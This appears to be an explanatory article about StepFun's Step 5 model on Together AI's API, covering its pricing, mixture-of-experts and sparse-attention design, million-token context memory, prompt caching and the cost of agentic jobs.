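# StepFun's Step 5 on the Together AI API

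## What became available on Together AI, and when?

Step 5 is a large language model, a program that produces text and computer code one short piece at a time. The Shanghai company StepFun released it on 1 December 2026 for long jobs in which a model plans, uses software tools and checks its own results. On 5 December the American cloud company Together AI listed it in a guide for developers, *StepFun Step 5 API* (2026). The listing gives a context window of one million tokens and prices of $1.00 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens. Customers pay for access to the model, which stays on machines in a data centre. Their programs send it material over the internet and receive text back.

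### StepFun and Together AI

StepFun (阶跃星辰) was founded in 2023, according to the developer-tools directory entry *StepFun API*. Besides language models, it offers image generation and editing, speech recognition, voice cloning and real-time spoken conversation, according to API Evangelist's company profile, *StepFun*. It also releases much of its work for free, and has more than a dozen collections on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. These include audio models, a theorem prover and earlier Step models. There was no Step 4, and Step 5's recent forerunners were smaller and faster models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) presents one of them as narrowing the gap between open models and the best closed ones. StepFun then added image understanding to make Step 3.7 Flash, according to NVIDIA's *Step 3.7 Flash* page.

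Together AI mainly sells access to other companies' models. It calls itself an "AI Native Cloud" and offers more than 200 models for text, images, video, code and audio. Customers can also train models further on their own data and rent clusters of NVIDIA chips. Most of its language models come from developers that publish their models for download, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Meta. Its customers include the code editor Cursor and *The Washington Post*, and it has raised $800 million in a Series C round. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI notified customers of a leak affecting some of the prompts they had submitted to its serverless service in June and July 2026. That was before Step 5 or its preview was public, but pay-per-token models such as Step 5 belong to the same line of business.

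### What the terms of the listing mean

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Language models read and write in tokens, and providers bill by the token. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including instructions, documents, and earlier turns of the conversation. Output tokens are everything the model generates, including the thinking it does before it answers. Providers price the two separately because generating a token takes more computation than reading one. On Together AI, an output token of Step 5 costs 2.7 times as much as an input token.

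The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account in one request. *Step 5 Preview*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, equates one million tokens to about 1,500 A4 pages in 12-point Arial. A sizeable body of program code or a long case file would fit. The customer pays only for the tokens in the request, not for the full window.

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Here it connects the customer's software to a model on someone else's computers. People can also try models in a chat window, but companies use the API to build a model into a product or to process a thousand files overnight.

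Together AI sells most of this access as serverless inference. Inference means running a trained model, and "serverless" means the customer neither rents nor manages the servers. The service has no minimum charge. Because customers share it, it can become overloaded, and a request can then fail with a "503 Service Unavailable" error. Together AI advises developers to wait and retry at growing intervals. Customers who need guaranteed capacity can reserve it or rent dedicated hardware.

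The listed rates are standard. Together AI also offers US-only processing for selected serverless models, at 25% more for both input and output. It is unclear whether Step 5 is one of them.

The last term, open weights, explains how a company like Together AI can have a catalogue of models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they hold nearly everything that makes it work. When a developer publishes them, any firm with enough hardware can download the model, run it and charge for access, subject to the licence. When Faisal (2026), in *StepFun Ships Step 5, a 600B-Parameter Model That Cuts AI Task Costs*, reported on the release on 2 December, StepFun had, unusually, published the weights of the preview version but not those of the finished model, which it had promised without giving a date.

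### From the September preview to the December listing

The model reached the public in two stages. On 20 September 2026, StepFun released Step 5 Preview and opened its API on separate platforms for China and the rest of the world. The launch announcement, *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026), describes a model with 600 billion parameters, 27 billion of them active per token, and the same million-token context window that Step 5 has now. StepFun also committed to publishing the weights on 15 October.

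StepFun kept to the date. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *OpenRouter周榜全球第二，这个国产模型终于开源了* (2026) that StepFun had put two versions on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar Chinese library. The two versions store numbers at different levels of precision, so they need different amounts of memory. StepFun's *Step-5-Preview* collection on Hugging Face includes a third, more compressed version. NVIDIA also offered the preview on a free trial endpoint.

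By then the preview was already heavily used. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model providers, ranks models by traffic. On 15 October Step 5 Preview was second there for both the day and the week, with about 18.8 trillion tokens in seven days, 智东西 reported. Traffic is a poor measure of quality, since a cheap model that writes at length can climb the ranking quickly, but it suggests why a reseller would want to offer the model.

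Together AI's table of serverless models, *Available models*, had no StepFun entry on 25 October, ten days after the weights came out. Step 5 Preview was in the company's catalogue by 22 November, so Together AI added it at some point in those four weeks.

StepFun released the finished Step 5 on the morning of 1 December, Beijing time. It kept the preview's architecture and tuned the model further for software engineering, tool use and professional work. 爱范儿, in *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026), gave the full list of places where people could use it that day:

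- StepFun's own open platform and its coding product, Step Code;
- the Chinese cloud services Alibaba Cloud Bailian and Tencent Cloud TokenHub;
- OpenRouter and Nous Research;
- the coding and office tools Command Code, OpenCode, Qoder, TRAE, WorkBuddy and Qianwen's office product.

Together AI is missing from that list. Its guide followed four days later, but the exact day it began serving Step 5 is unknown. It almost certainly began by 5 December, because the guide covers requests that Together AI's staff had run themselves. It most likely began between 1 and 5 December, though it may have opened access on launch day without announcing it. The company announces some other models more clearly. For instance, it introduced a Tencent model with a post headed "Tencent Hy4 is live on Together AI".

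The price did not change during this time. OpenRouter's *Step 5 Preview* page lists the preview at $1.00 and $2.70, and Faisal found the same prices for Step 5 on OpenRouter the day after its release. Together AI's prices match, so a developer has to choose between these sellers on other grounds, such as speed, reliability, data handling or an existing account.

### How a developer calls the model

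New customers first sign in to Together AI with Google or GitHub, then create an API key, a secret string that identifies which project to bill for each request. Together AI's *Manage your account* pages describe both steps.

Together AI accepts requests in a format that OpenAI devised for its own models and that much of the industry has since copied, so a developer can keep using OpenAI's software library and change only the web address, the API key and the model name. StepFun's own platform works the same way, and its sample code loads OpenAI's library and points it at StepFun's address. Moving an application between the two hosts is therefore a small job for basic requests, though optional features can differ.

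Users must specify a model on Together AI by its exact identifier, which consists of the developer's name, a slash and the model's name, as in "moonshotai/Kimi-K3" or "zai-org/GLM-5.3". The guide of 5 December gives the identifier for Step 5. Together AI recommends retrieving the current list of models from the API rather than relying on remembered names, because the catalogue changes most weeks.

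The simplest request contains the model string and a list of messages, and the reply contains the model's answer. An agentic task, in which the model calls tools and acts on their results over many steps, needs a loop. The developer's program sends the messages with a description of the available tools, such as a function that runs a test or searches a database. To call a tool, the model returns a structured request with the function's name and the values to pass to it. The program runs the function, appends the result to the messages and sends everything back, repeating the process until the model returns a final answer. The model has no direct access to the database or test machine, so the developer decides what each tool may do. Because the program usually resends the growing history at every step, a long task can use far more input tokens than output tokens.

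Step 5 accepts text, images and video and can output up to 64,000 tokens, according to StepFun's product description as reported in EconoTimes' *StepFun Says Step 5 Scores 40, Uses 53% Fewer Output Tokens* (2026). Video input appears to be new, since StepFun described the preview as a model for text and images. These specifications are for StepFun's own offering, and a reseller may support fewer input types or set a lower output limit. Together AI listed the preview with text and vision input, so it is reasonable to expect image support for Step 5 there, but video is worth testing before anyone builds on it.

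The output limit of 64,000 tokens, about 96 pages by the conversion above, is much smaller than the context window. A developer can therefore give the model 1,000 pages to read at once, but has to request a rewrite of all of them in parts, over several replies.

Together AI runs many models on its own service, but it also resells "passthrough" models, which run on another provider's infrastructure. Together AI forwards each request to that provider, which handles the contents under its own data policy. Passthrough chat models work only in streaming mode, where the answer arrives piece by piece, and any other request returns an error. They also do not work for organisations that have zero data retention switched on, which is the default for new organisations. Before such an organisation can use them, an administrator must allow Together AI to store prompts and responses, and then enable passthrough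 models.

It is not clear whether Step 5 is one of them. While StepFun withholds the weights from the public, Together AI needs either a private copy or a provider it can forward requests to, and both are plausible. Customers with confidential material should find out which applies before sending any.

Customers who already use Step 5 Preview on Together AI also can't be sure whether the company will redirect their requests to Step 5. Together AI's documented lifecycle policy treats a release as an upgrade if it belongs to the same family, behaves much like its predecessor and costs at most 10% more. The company then redirects requests from the old name to the new model after three days' notice. If the new release behaves very differently, for example by being much more or less wordy, the company keeps both available for two weeks and leaves customers to switch themselves. Step 5 has the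 same architecture and price as the preview, which suggests a redirect. But StepFun's main claim is that Step 5 uses far fewer output tokens, and the policy lists a large change in verbosity as a reason to treat a model as new.

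## How is Step 5 built, and how does it handle a million tokens?

Step 5 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, turn each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers adjusts in turn. The model then uses the final list to predict the next token. Because Step 5 is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 27 billion of its 600 billion parameters, or weights, for any one token. Most of the public technical detail is about Step 5 Preview, which has the same base architecture.

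### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the word "it" can take its meaning from a noun three sentences back. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a conventional "dense" model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network and uses all of its parameters. A mixture of experts replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them.

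Within one layer, the process runs as follows:

1. A small component called the router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a learned matrix, which gives one score for each expert.
2. The model keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Each of the chosen experts processes the token and produces a new list of numbers.
4. The model multiplies each result by a weight based on that expert's score, then adds the results together.

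Many designs also include a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the scores. If x is the token's list of numbers, S the shared expert, E₁, E₂ and so on the routed experts, and g their weights, the layer computes:

output = S(x) + the sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the chosen experts

The next layer has its own router and experts, so a token takes a new route at each layer. The router and experts are trained together, and any division of labour among the experts comes from that training, not from anyone assigning them subjects such as law or chemistry.

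Step 3.5 Flash, one of Step 5's smaller predecessors, has typical proportions. Modular, which makes software for running models, lists 288 experts in the model's configuration, and each token uses eight of them. That is under 3% of the experts, but the active share of all parameters is nearly twice as high because every token also uses attention and the shared expert. Step 5 uses 27 billion of its 600 billion parameters for each token, or 4.5%.

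### What the design saves, and what it doesn't

Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so Step 5 performs roughly 54 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would perform 1.2 trillion, about 22 times as many. These estimates exclude the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with each other, which grow with the length of the text and can outnumber the rest.

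The memory required depends on the total number of parameters. Each token may use different experts, and a few hundred tokens will together use most of the model, so the host has to keep the whole model in memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 600 billion parameters take up 1.2 terabytes, compared with 0.3 terabytes at four bits.

*StepFun, Step 5 Preview 가중치 공개* (Park, 2026), a post on the Korean forum for users of the PyTorch software, gives the sizes of the preview's three published versions as about 1.21 terabytes, 650 gigabytes and 394 gigabytes. The largest, at 16 bits, is close to the simple sum above, but the smallest, at four bits, is nearly a third larger. StepFun compressed only the routed experts in most of the layers, and left attention, the shared experts, the routers and the image encoder at 16 bits. The four-bit format also stores a scaling factor for every 16 numbers.

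The file sizes also show where the parameters are. StepFun's Hugging Face listing gives the exact total as 604 billion. At one byte per parameter, the middle version would be 604 gigabytes. It is about 46 gigabytes larger because about 46 billion parameters still take two bytes each. More than 90% of the model therefore consists of routed experts, most of which are inactive for any given token.

This is practical for a host because many customers share one copy of the weights. When the host processes their requests together, it can read an expert from memory once for several users, but each user receives tokens more slowly. In NVIDIA's own measurements of the four-bit preview, which Park describes, each chip in a large GB300 system produced about 7,800 tokens per second when each user received about 14. When each user received about 100 tokens per second, the output per chip fell to about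 3,700.

### Why long contexts are expensive

In attention, the model computes three sets of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, giving more weight to those that match closely, then averages the values using those weights. Each layer runs many copies of this process, called heads, in parallel so that they can track different relationships.

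With full attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so reading a million-token prompt takes about 500 billion comparisons per head in every layer. A prompt half as long takes about 125 billion, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The work in the feed-forward part only doubles when the number of tokens doubles.

The second cost is memory. A model writes one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as it does so. Servers therefore store them instead of computing them again for every new token. This store is the key-value cache. For standard attention its size is:

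cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head size is how many numbers each contains. The cache grows in proportion to the text, and each request needs its own cache, though all requests can share the weights. At long contexts, the cache takes up most of a GPU's memory, according to Zhang. Zhang's blog post traces the history of methods for reducing both resource demands.

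### StepFun's earlier solutions

StepFun had worked on these problems in two earlier designs. It designed Step-3, from 2025, to generate text as cheaply as possible. The model had 321 billion parameters, 38 billion of them active, and used multi-matrix factorization attention, which breaks the large matrix that produces the queries into smaller ones. This lets the model have many query heads while storing only one shared key and value per token in each layer, which keeps the cache small.

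StepFun also released Step-3 with a serving method called attention-FFN (feed-forward network) disaggregation. One group of machines handles attention, another handles the experts, and the two exchange intermediate results. During generation, attention mostly reads the cache from memory, while the experts do heavy arithmetic when many requests arrive together. Separating them lets a host choose suitable hardware for each. StepFun presented this as a way to run the model efficiently on cheaper chips as well as on the best ones.

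Step 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, handled attention differently. Three of every four layers used a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens (512 in Modular's configuration). The fourth layer used full attention, which covers the whole text. StepFun says on its page for *Step 3.5 Flash* that this pattern let the model offer a 256,000-token context window at low cost.

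The same model used multi-token prediction to generate text faster. Small extra components predict several upcoming tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the predictions before the first mistake and discards the rest. When several predictions are correct, the model produces several tokens in little more than the time it takes to produce one. The extra components account for only 0.81 billion of the model's 196.81 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA. StepFun reported typical speeds of 100 to 300 tokens per second. Step 3.7 Flash kept the 3:1 pattern, the 512-token window and multi-token prediction, and added a 1.8-billion-parameter component for images, according to the model's guide from vLLM, a free program for running models.

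### How the preview reads a long text

The preview has 92 layers, about twice as many as Step 3.5 Flash, and StepFun kept them narrow to limit the total size. Attention again follows the 3:1 pattern, with 69 sliding-window layers and 23 that cover the whole context. StepFun also tested several kinds of linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. According to 智东西's report on StepFun's technical blog, the differences in performance were small and sliding windows were the simplest option. Sliding windows also worked better with speculative decoding, which guesses tokens ahead and then checks them.

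The main change is in the 23 long-range layers, where StepFun replaced full attention with a method it calls Sparse GQA. Full attention in these layers alone would still take a lot of computation at a million tokens. Grouped-query attention (GQA) is a common way to shrink the cache by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. "Sparse" means the model first selects the parts of the text that look relevant, then applies attention only to those.

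The model selects text in blocks of eight neighbouring tokens. A light component called the indexer keeps a compressed description of each block, so a million-token text becomes 125,000 descriptions to search. The model selects blocks separately for each group of heads, up to 512 blocks or 4,096 tokens per group, which is about 0.4% of a million-token text. It then reads the original keys and values for those tokens, along with the ones already available in the current block.

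Picking scattered blocks for each token separately leaves a GPU doing many small, inefficient jobs. Neighbouring tokens tend to need the same passages, so the system merges their selections and processes them together. StepFun acknowledged that grouped-query attention makes such problems worse than two alternatives with a more compact cache would, but chose it because it was more accurate on long contexts in its experiments and easier to split across several GPUs.

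If the preview had the same 64 query heads of size 128 as Step 3.5 Flash's full-attention layers, ordinary full attention in 23 layers would need roughly 750 billion operations for the millionth token, 14 times the 54 billion that the active parameters need. Reading only 4,096 tokens cuts this to about 3 billion. The indexer adds to that figure. Blocks of eight reduce its search work by a factor of eight, but it still has to search every block, so its work grows with the length of the text.

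The table shows how the three designs compare.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Layers | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3 | 321 billion | 38 billion | 11.8% | 61 | Multi-matrix factorization |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 197 billion | 11 billion | 5.6% | 45 | 3 sliding-window layers to 1 full |
| Step 5 Preview | 604 billion | 27 billion | 4.5% | 92 | 3 sliding-window layers to 1 sparse |

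Step 5 is nearly twice the size of Step-3 but uses fewer parameters per token. Of the earlier methods, the preview definitely keeps the mixture of experts and the 3:1 pattern. 智东西's account describes grouped-query attention in the long-range layers and doesn't mention multi-matrix factorization or multi-token prediction. StepFun's interest in speculative decoding is consistent with multi-token prediction, but isn't enough to confirm that the preview uses it. Whoever runs the model chooses whether to put attention and experts on separate machines, so Together AI could do either without any visible difference to customers.

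### How much memory a million tokens need

The cache formula needs the number and size of the key-value heads, which 智东西's account leaves out. The following estimate uses Step 3.5 Flash's eight key-value heads of size 128 and its 512-token window, together with the preview's published layer pattern. It shows the likely scale, but the true figure could easily be half or double.

At 16 bits, one token takes up 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes in each layer. If all 92 layers stored the whole text, a million tokens would need 4,096 × 92 × 1,000,000 bytes, or about 377 gigabytes. But the sliding-window layers need to store only the last 512 tokens. The formula therefore splits in two:

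- 23 long-range layers: 4,096 × 23 × 1,000,000 = 94.2 gigabytes
- 69 sliding-window layers: 4,096 × 69 × 512 = 0.14 gigabytes

The total is about 94 gigabytes, a quarter of the original figure. Nearly all of that saving comes from the sliding windows. Sparse selection doesn't reduce the total further, because a block that is irrelevant to one token may matter to the next, so the server has to keep every block. Zhang describes this as typical of sparse attention, which saves computation but leaves the full cache in place. Selection does reduce the amount of data the GPU reads for each new token. On the same assumptions, the GPU reads about 0.4 gigabytes plus the indexer's descriptions, instead of 94 gigabytes.

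Storing the cache at eight bits, a standard option for other models, would halve it again to about 47 gigabytes. vLLM's *GLM 5.3*, a guide to running another Chinese model with a million-token window, includes eight-bit storage in the basic settings. According to the guide, whether a full window fits depends on cache memory, and the main remedy is to limit how many requests the server handles at once.

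In the preview's model card, the example machine for the 8-bit version has eight NVIDIA H200 chips with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. The weights take up 650 gigabytes, which leaves 478. By the estimate above, that is enough for about five full-length requests at 16 bits, or about 50 requests of 100,000 tokens each. Fewer would fit in practice, because the server also needs memory for the indexer and intermediate results.

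According to Park, StepFun's model card describes the suggested hardware for the 16-bit version as a starting point for loading the weights, with no guarantee of enough memory for a million-token request. If memory runs short, the operator has to lower the maximum length or the number of simultaneous requests. The vLLM recipe for the four-bit version sets the maximum length at 320,000 tokens on four B300 chips.

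That lower limit is odd, because four B300 chips have 1,152 gigabytes of memory and the compressed weights leave about 758 free. By the estimate, 320,000 tokens need only 30 gigabytes. Either the preview's cache is much larger than Step 3.5 Flash's settings imply, or the recipe sets the limit for another reason, such as a software limitation or to leave room for many users. A host may offer a smaller window than a model's advertised one, though Together AI offers the full window for Step 5.

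### Keeping a deep model stable in training

A 92-layer model is harder to train than a shallow one because small numerical errors can grow from layer to layer. StepFun trained the preview largely with 8-bit numbers, which are fast to process but have limited range and precision. Some values grew out of control, as did some of the gradients used to adjust the model's parameters, and a bad spike of this kind can ruin weeks of work.

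智东西 describes three remedies. StepFun stored the lists of numbers that pass between layers at 32 bits, which cut the most extreme values almost tenfold with little overhead. It also used 32 bits for the scaling factors in the normalisation steps, which keep values within a steady range. At low precision, a factor at a critical value could repeatedly switch part of the model on and off, making the output swing back and forth.

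The last remedy dealt with the gradient spikes. StepFun found that they began in certain middle layers, not in noisy data or the output layer, and grew by several orders of magnitude within a few layers. Very few gradients were involved, so the company capped only the most extreme four in every ten million in each layer, and the training curve became visibly smoother. These are StepFun's own findings, and they explain how it could train such a deep model at all, not how well the model performs.

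### Accepting a million tokens and using them well

With a million-token window, the model can process a request of that size, but it won't necessarily find the right sentence on page 900 or detect that it contradicts one on page 12. According to the preview's model card, the limit covers input and output together, so a developer who leaves room for the longest possible answer, 64,000 tokens, can send at most 936,000.

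The preview's design gives some reason to expect uneven results. Sparse selection is well suited to finding a single clause in a long contract, since the relevant passage is short and a good indexer should find it. Counting every late payment in a thousand pages of invoices is harder, because the evidence may be spread over far more than the 4,096 tokens that a group of heads attends to at once. However, the model makes a new selection at each layer and for each new token of the answer, and earlier tokens already contain information from the text around them. Only tests can show how far this makes up for the limit.

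StepFun has published one measurement of the selection step. Its "information coverage" was 78.06%, against 79.09% for a more detailed version that needs more compute, so working in blocks of eight loses very little. But this tests only one component. It doesn't measure how often the whole model correctly answers questions about a long document, or how its accuracy changes between 100,000 and a million tokens.

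The most relevant independent test is AA-LCR, which Artificial Analysis uses to measure long-context reasoning. Version 1.1 was one of ten tests in the Intelligence Index when Artificial Analysis gave the preview an overall score of 44 in September, but a weak result on one test may not be apparent from a composite of ten. For the finished model, the launch-day results that 爱范儿 reported cover coding, command-line work and professional tasks, with no separate long-context score. There is therefore no good public basis for saying how accurate Step 5 is near its context limit.

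StepFun's demonstrations are more impressive, but they test something slightly different. In one, the preview worked for more than three hours, reading a large amount of documentation for a small circuit board and turning the board into a Bluetooth keyboard with voice input. In another, StepFun gave it 24 hours to speed up a piece of GPU code. It tried changes, measured each one and went back to the best earlier version when a change made things worse. Both jobs require a model to keep track of a long history, but StepFun chose the examples itself and didn't say how many tokens the context held at any point.

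A long job can also run without a long context. According to StepFun's announcement of the weights, the preview's training included context compression, so the model learned to condense the state of a task and continue from the shorter version. An agent can work this way for a whole day without its context coming near a million tokens. This saves money and memory, but anything the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent can look it up again.

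It makes sense for developers with long documents to test Step 5 on them before relying on the full window. One simple method is to put known facts at the beginning, middle and end of a real file, then ask some questions that need one of those facts and others that need several. Repeating this at 100,000, 300,000 and 900,000 tokens would show whether and where accuracy drops. At Together AI's listed price, the input for one question at 900,000 tokens costs about 90 cents.

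## What does a job cost at these prices?

At Together AI's listed rates for Step 5, the cost of a job in dollars is:

cost = (input tokens × 1.00 + output tokens × 2.70) ÷ 1,000,000

Together AI lists no separate rate for thinking, which is almost certainly billed as output, so a short answer can cost much more than its length suggests. If the model thinks for 10,000 tokens and then writes a one-page reply of 700 tokens, the output costs 2.9 cents, about 15 times as much as the reply alone.

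### Single requests

Suppose a lawyer's software sends a case file of 200,000 tokens, or about 300 pages, and gets back 5,000 tokens of thinking and analysis. The input costs $0.20 and the output $0.0135, for a total of $0.2135.

The most expensive single request fills the whole context window, with 936,000 tokens of input and the maximum 64,000 tokens of output. The input costs $0.936 and the output $0.1728, for a total of about $1.11.

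Input makes up most of the cost in both cases because it is much longer than the output. Output becomes the larger cost once it is more than about 37% as long as the input. For example, a 2,000-token brief that leads to 10,000 tokens of thinking and drafting costs 2.9 cents, and over 90% of that is for output.

### Why long tasks cost so much more

In an agentic task, the cost of resending the history adds up quickly. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns to repair a program. Its first request has 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. Each turn then adds 3,000 tokens to the history, 1,000 written by the model and 2,000 returned by its tools.

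The first turn sends 20,000 tokens, the second 23,000, and the fiftieth 167,000. The total is:

50 × 20,000 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 1,000,000 + 3,675,000 = 4,675,000 input tokens

The input therefore costs $4.675, and the model's 50,000 output tokens add $0.135, for a total of $4.81. The session contains only 167,000 tokens of distinct input, so the customer pays to send each one 28 times on average. The customer also pays for the model's output again as input on later turns.

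For a job of n turns that starts with s tokens and adds a tokens per turn, the general formula is:

total input = n × s + a × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The second part grows with the square of the number of turns. If the same job takes 100 turns instead of 50, it costs $17.12, or 3.6 times as much. An agent that takes unnecessary steps or repeats failed ones can therefore run up a large bill even when each request looks cheap.

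### How prompt caching reduces the bill

Nearly all the text in each new request is identical to the text in the one before, so processing it again is wasted work. Prompt caching avoids most of this. Cloudflare's *Prompt caching* explains that a model first processes the input, a stage called prefill, and then generates the output. Prefill fills the key-value cache, and with prompt caching the server keeps that cache after it replies. If the next request begins with the same text, the server processes only the new part, so the answer starts sooner.

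Together AI caches input tokens automatically. It charges a lower rate for reused tokens only on models that have a cached input price in its catalogue.

*Together AI API*, a catalogue from the reseller LLM Gateway, lists cached input for Step 5 on Together AI at $0.10 per million tokens, 90% below the normal input price. The figure is probably right, because LLM Gateway's cached prices for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash match those in Together AI's own table, which predates Step 5. It is still worth checking against Together AI's current catalogue, since the discounts vary widely. In the older table, cached input cost 2% of the normal price on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33% on Qwen3.7 Max, and several other models had no discount.

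At $0.10, and if the server finds all the repeated text in its cache, the 50-turn job costs:

- $0.167 for 167,000 new input tokens
- $0.451 for 4,508,000 repeated input tokens
- $0.135 for 50,000 output tokens

The total is $0.75, 84% less than without caching. If Together AI charged 5% of the normal price for cached input instead of 10%, the total would be about $0.53.

The table gives the cost of the same kind of job at different lengths. The last column assumes a cached price of $0.10 and a perfect cache.

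| Turns | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 335,000 | $0.36 | $0.10 |
| 25 | 1,400,000 | $1.47 | $0.29 |
| 50 | 4,675,000 | $4.81 | $0.75 |
| 100 | 16,850,000 | $17.12 | $2.24 |
| 200 | 63,700,000 | $64.24 | $7.47 |

Caching makes long jobs affordable, but the cost still rises faster than the number of turns. In the 50-turn job, repeated text accounts for 60% of the bill even at the lower cached rate, and output for 18%.

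Some companies also charge extra to store text in the cache. OpenAI, for example, charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input on its GPT-6 models, but 25% more than the normal price for text it stores in the cache. Together AI's table lists no such charge.

### What breaks the cache

The keys and values for a token depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one word near the start of a prompt invalidates the stored results for everything after that word. Together AI therefore discounts a prompt only up to its first difference from a stored one, and charges the full input price for the rest.

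A common mistake is to put the current time in the first line of the instructions. Each request then differs from the last almost from the start, and the 50-turn job costs about $4.81 again. Changing the list of tools partway through a job can have the same effect, because tool descriptions usually come near the start. Modular advises developers to put fixed material first and changing material last.

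The order also matters when several questions concern the same document. Ten separate questions about the 200,000-token case file, each with 5,000 tokens of output, cost about $2.14 in total if each question comes before the document, because no request can reuse the processing from the one before. If the document comes first, it is charged at full price only in the first request. The other nine requests cost about 3.4 cents each, and the total falls to $0.52. Asking all ten questions in one request would cost about $0.34, though the model might answer each one less carefully.

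Developers can also save money by shortening the history, even though this breaks the cache. Suppose the repair agent stops after 25 turns, has the model condense the history into 5,000 tokens, and continues from the original instructions plus that summary. The first request after that can reuse only the original 20,000 tokens from the cache, but all later requests are much shorter than they would have been. Including the cost of writing the summary, the 50-turn job costs $3.17 instead of $4.81 without caching, and $0.61 instead of $0.75 with caching. The smaller saving with caching may not be worth the loss of detail.

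Even a perfect prompt does not guarantee a discount, because Together AI's serverless cache is shared by many customers and keeps entries only for a short time, which customers cannot set. Entries are kept briefly because they take up so much memory. vLLM (2026) lists pressure on this kind of cache as one of three main challenges in serving agents, since a host has to move stored data out of GPU memory between turns to keep many sessions running. At the earlier rough estimate of 94 gigabytes per million tokens, the repair agent's session would take up about 16 gigabytes by its last turn. If the agent waits an hour for a test to finish or a person to approve a change, the server may well have deleted the data.

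If the cache is empty on the fiftieth turn, late in the job, that turn costs about 15 cents more, a fifth of the whole job's cost with perfect caching. The whole job costs $1.16 if the server finds 90% of the repeated tokens in the cache, and $2.78 if it finds 50%.

High cache hit rates are possible in practice. NVIDIA reports that a team of four agents running Anthropic's Opus model got 97.2% of its input from the cache, close to the 96% that a perfect cache would give in the repair example. But those agents used a service with a closely managed cache, and Together AI promises only best-effort caching to serverless customers. It recommends dedicated hardware to customers who need predictable caching, because other customers' traffic can't push their data out of the cache there.

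The harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, affects the bill as much as the host does. Together AI's *Making open models work for long-horizon agentic workloads*, written with the software company Ollama, treats protecting the cache as a job for every level "from the harness to the GPU". When a harness splits work among several agents, a helper agent can start with or without a copy of the main agent's history. Copying a history of 100,000 tokens adds about one cent to the helper's first request if the cache is intact and ten cents if it isn't. Starting without the history avoids this cost, but the main agent then has to explain the task.

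Developers can measure the cost of a real job before committing to a budget. Replies in OpenAI's format normally include the number of input and output tokens, and often the number of cached tokens. Multiplying these counts by the three prices gives the job's cost, which developers can compare with the best case.

### Whether the batch discount applies

Together AI also offers batch processing for work that can wait. The customer uploads a file of up to 50,000 requests and downloads the results later. According to Together AI's documentation, batches of under 1,000 requests typically finish in minutes, and larger ones have a target of 24 hours.

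Together AI's pages are inconsistent about which models get a discount for batch jobs. *Batch Inference*, a product page, advertises savings of up to 50% on most serverless models. The documentation limits the discount to a list of selected models, with all others billed at the standard rate. *Overview*, a version of that documentation from before Step 5's release, lists only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the speech-recognition model Whisper.

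The documentation is the better guide because Together AI calls it the authoritative source for developers. Customers can expect to pay full price for batches unless the current list of models with a batch discount includes Step 5.

Suppose a company wants to sort 10,000 customer letters by topic. Each request has 800 tokens of input and produces 300 tokens of output, mostly thinking. The input costs $8.00 and the output $8.10, so the job costs $16.10 at standard rates and would cost $8.05 with the discount. Together AI recommends limiting the output to four tokens for this kind of work, but that limit could cut Step 5 off before it finishes thinking and names a topic. A developer would need to allow more tokens or find a way to turn the thinking off.

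Together AI charges only for the successful responses in a batch. If a customer cancels the batch, the company still charges for the responses it has already produced.

Even if confirmed, a batch discount would do little to lower the cost of the long agentic tasks that StepFun designed Step 5 for. Each turn depends on the result of the previous one, so an agent can't submit all 50 turns together in one file. Batches suit large sets of independent documents.

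### Whether the US-only surcharge applies

Customers who want US-only processing send their requests to a separate Together AI address and pay a 25% surcharge on everything, including cached input. With the surcharge, the case-file request would cost $0.27 instead of $0.21. The 50-turn job would cost $0.94 with perfect caching, or $6.01 without any.

It is unclear whether Step 5 qualifies, so a customer legally required to keep data in the country should get confirmation from the company first. For any other region, Together AI directs customers to dedicated hardware there.

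## Does Step 5 finish work with fewer tokens, and why?

Step 5 uses about half as many output tokens per task as Step 5 Preview, according to figures that StepFun took from Artificial Analysis's tests. StepFun's launch text, which 爱范儿 carried, gives three comparisons with the preview:

- 38% fewer output tokens over the whole suite of tests;
- 53% fewer output tokens per task, as a weighted average;
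- 36% lower API cost per task, also as a weighted average.

Step 5's scores rose on the same tests, so it didn't save tokens simply by giving up earlier.

### Why the three percentages differ

The 38% figure counts every token in the suite equally, so the tests that produce the most text dominate it. A weighted average gives each test a fixed weight, however many questions it contains.

Suppose a suite has one test with 1,000 science questions that take 10,000 output tokens each, and another with 100 programming tasks that take 40,000 each. A new model uses 30% fewer tokens on the questions and 59% fewer on the programming tasks. The total falls from 14 million tokens to 8.64 million, a cut of 38%. The average per task, with the two tests weighted equally, falls from 25,000 to 11,700, a cut of 53%.

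Those numbers are made up, but the cuts on real tests also vary widely. *实测阶跃STEP-5*, from the Chinese technology publication 光锥智能 (2026), lists StepFun's figures for some of these tests. Output fell by 63% on Terminal-Bench, where a model uses a computer's command line, and token use fell by 35% to 47% on two tests of office work.

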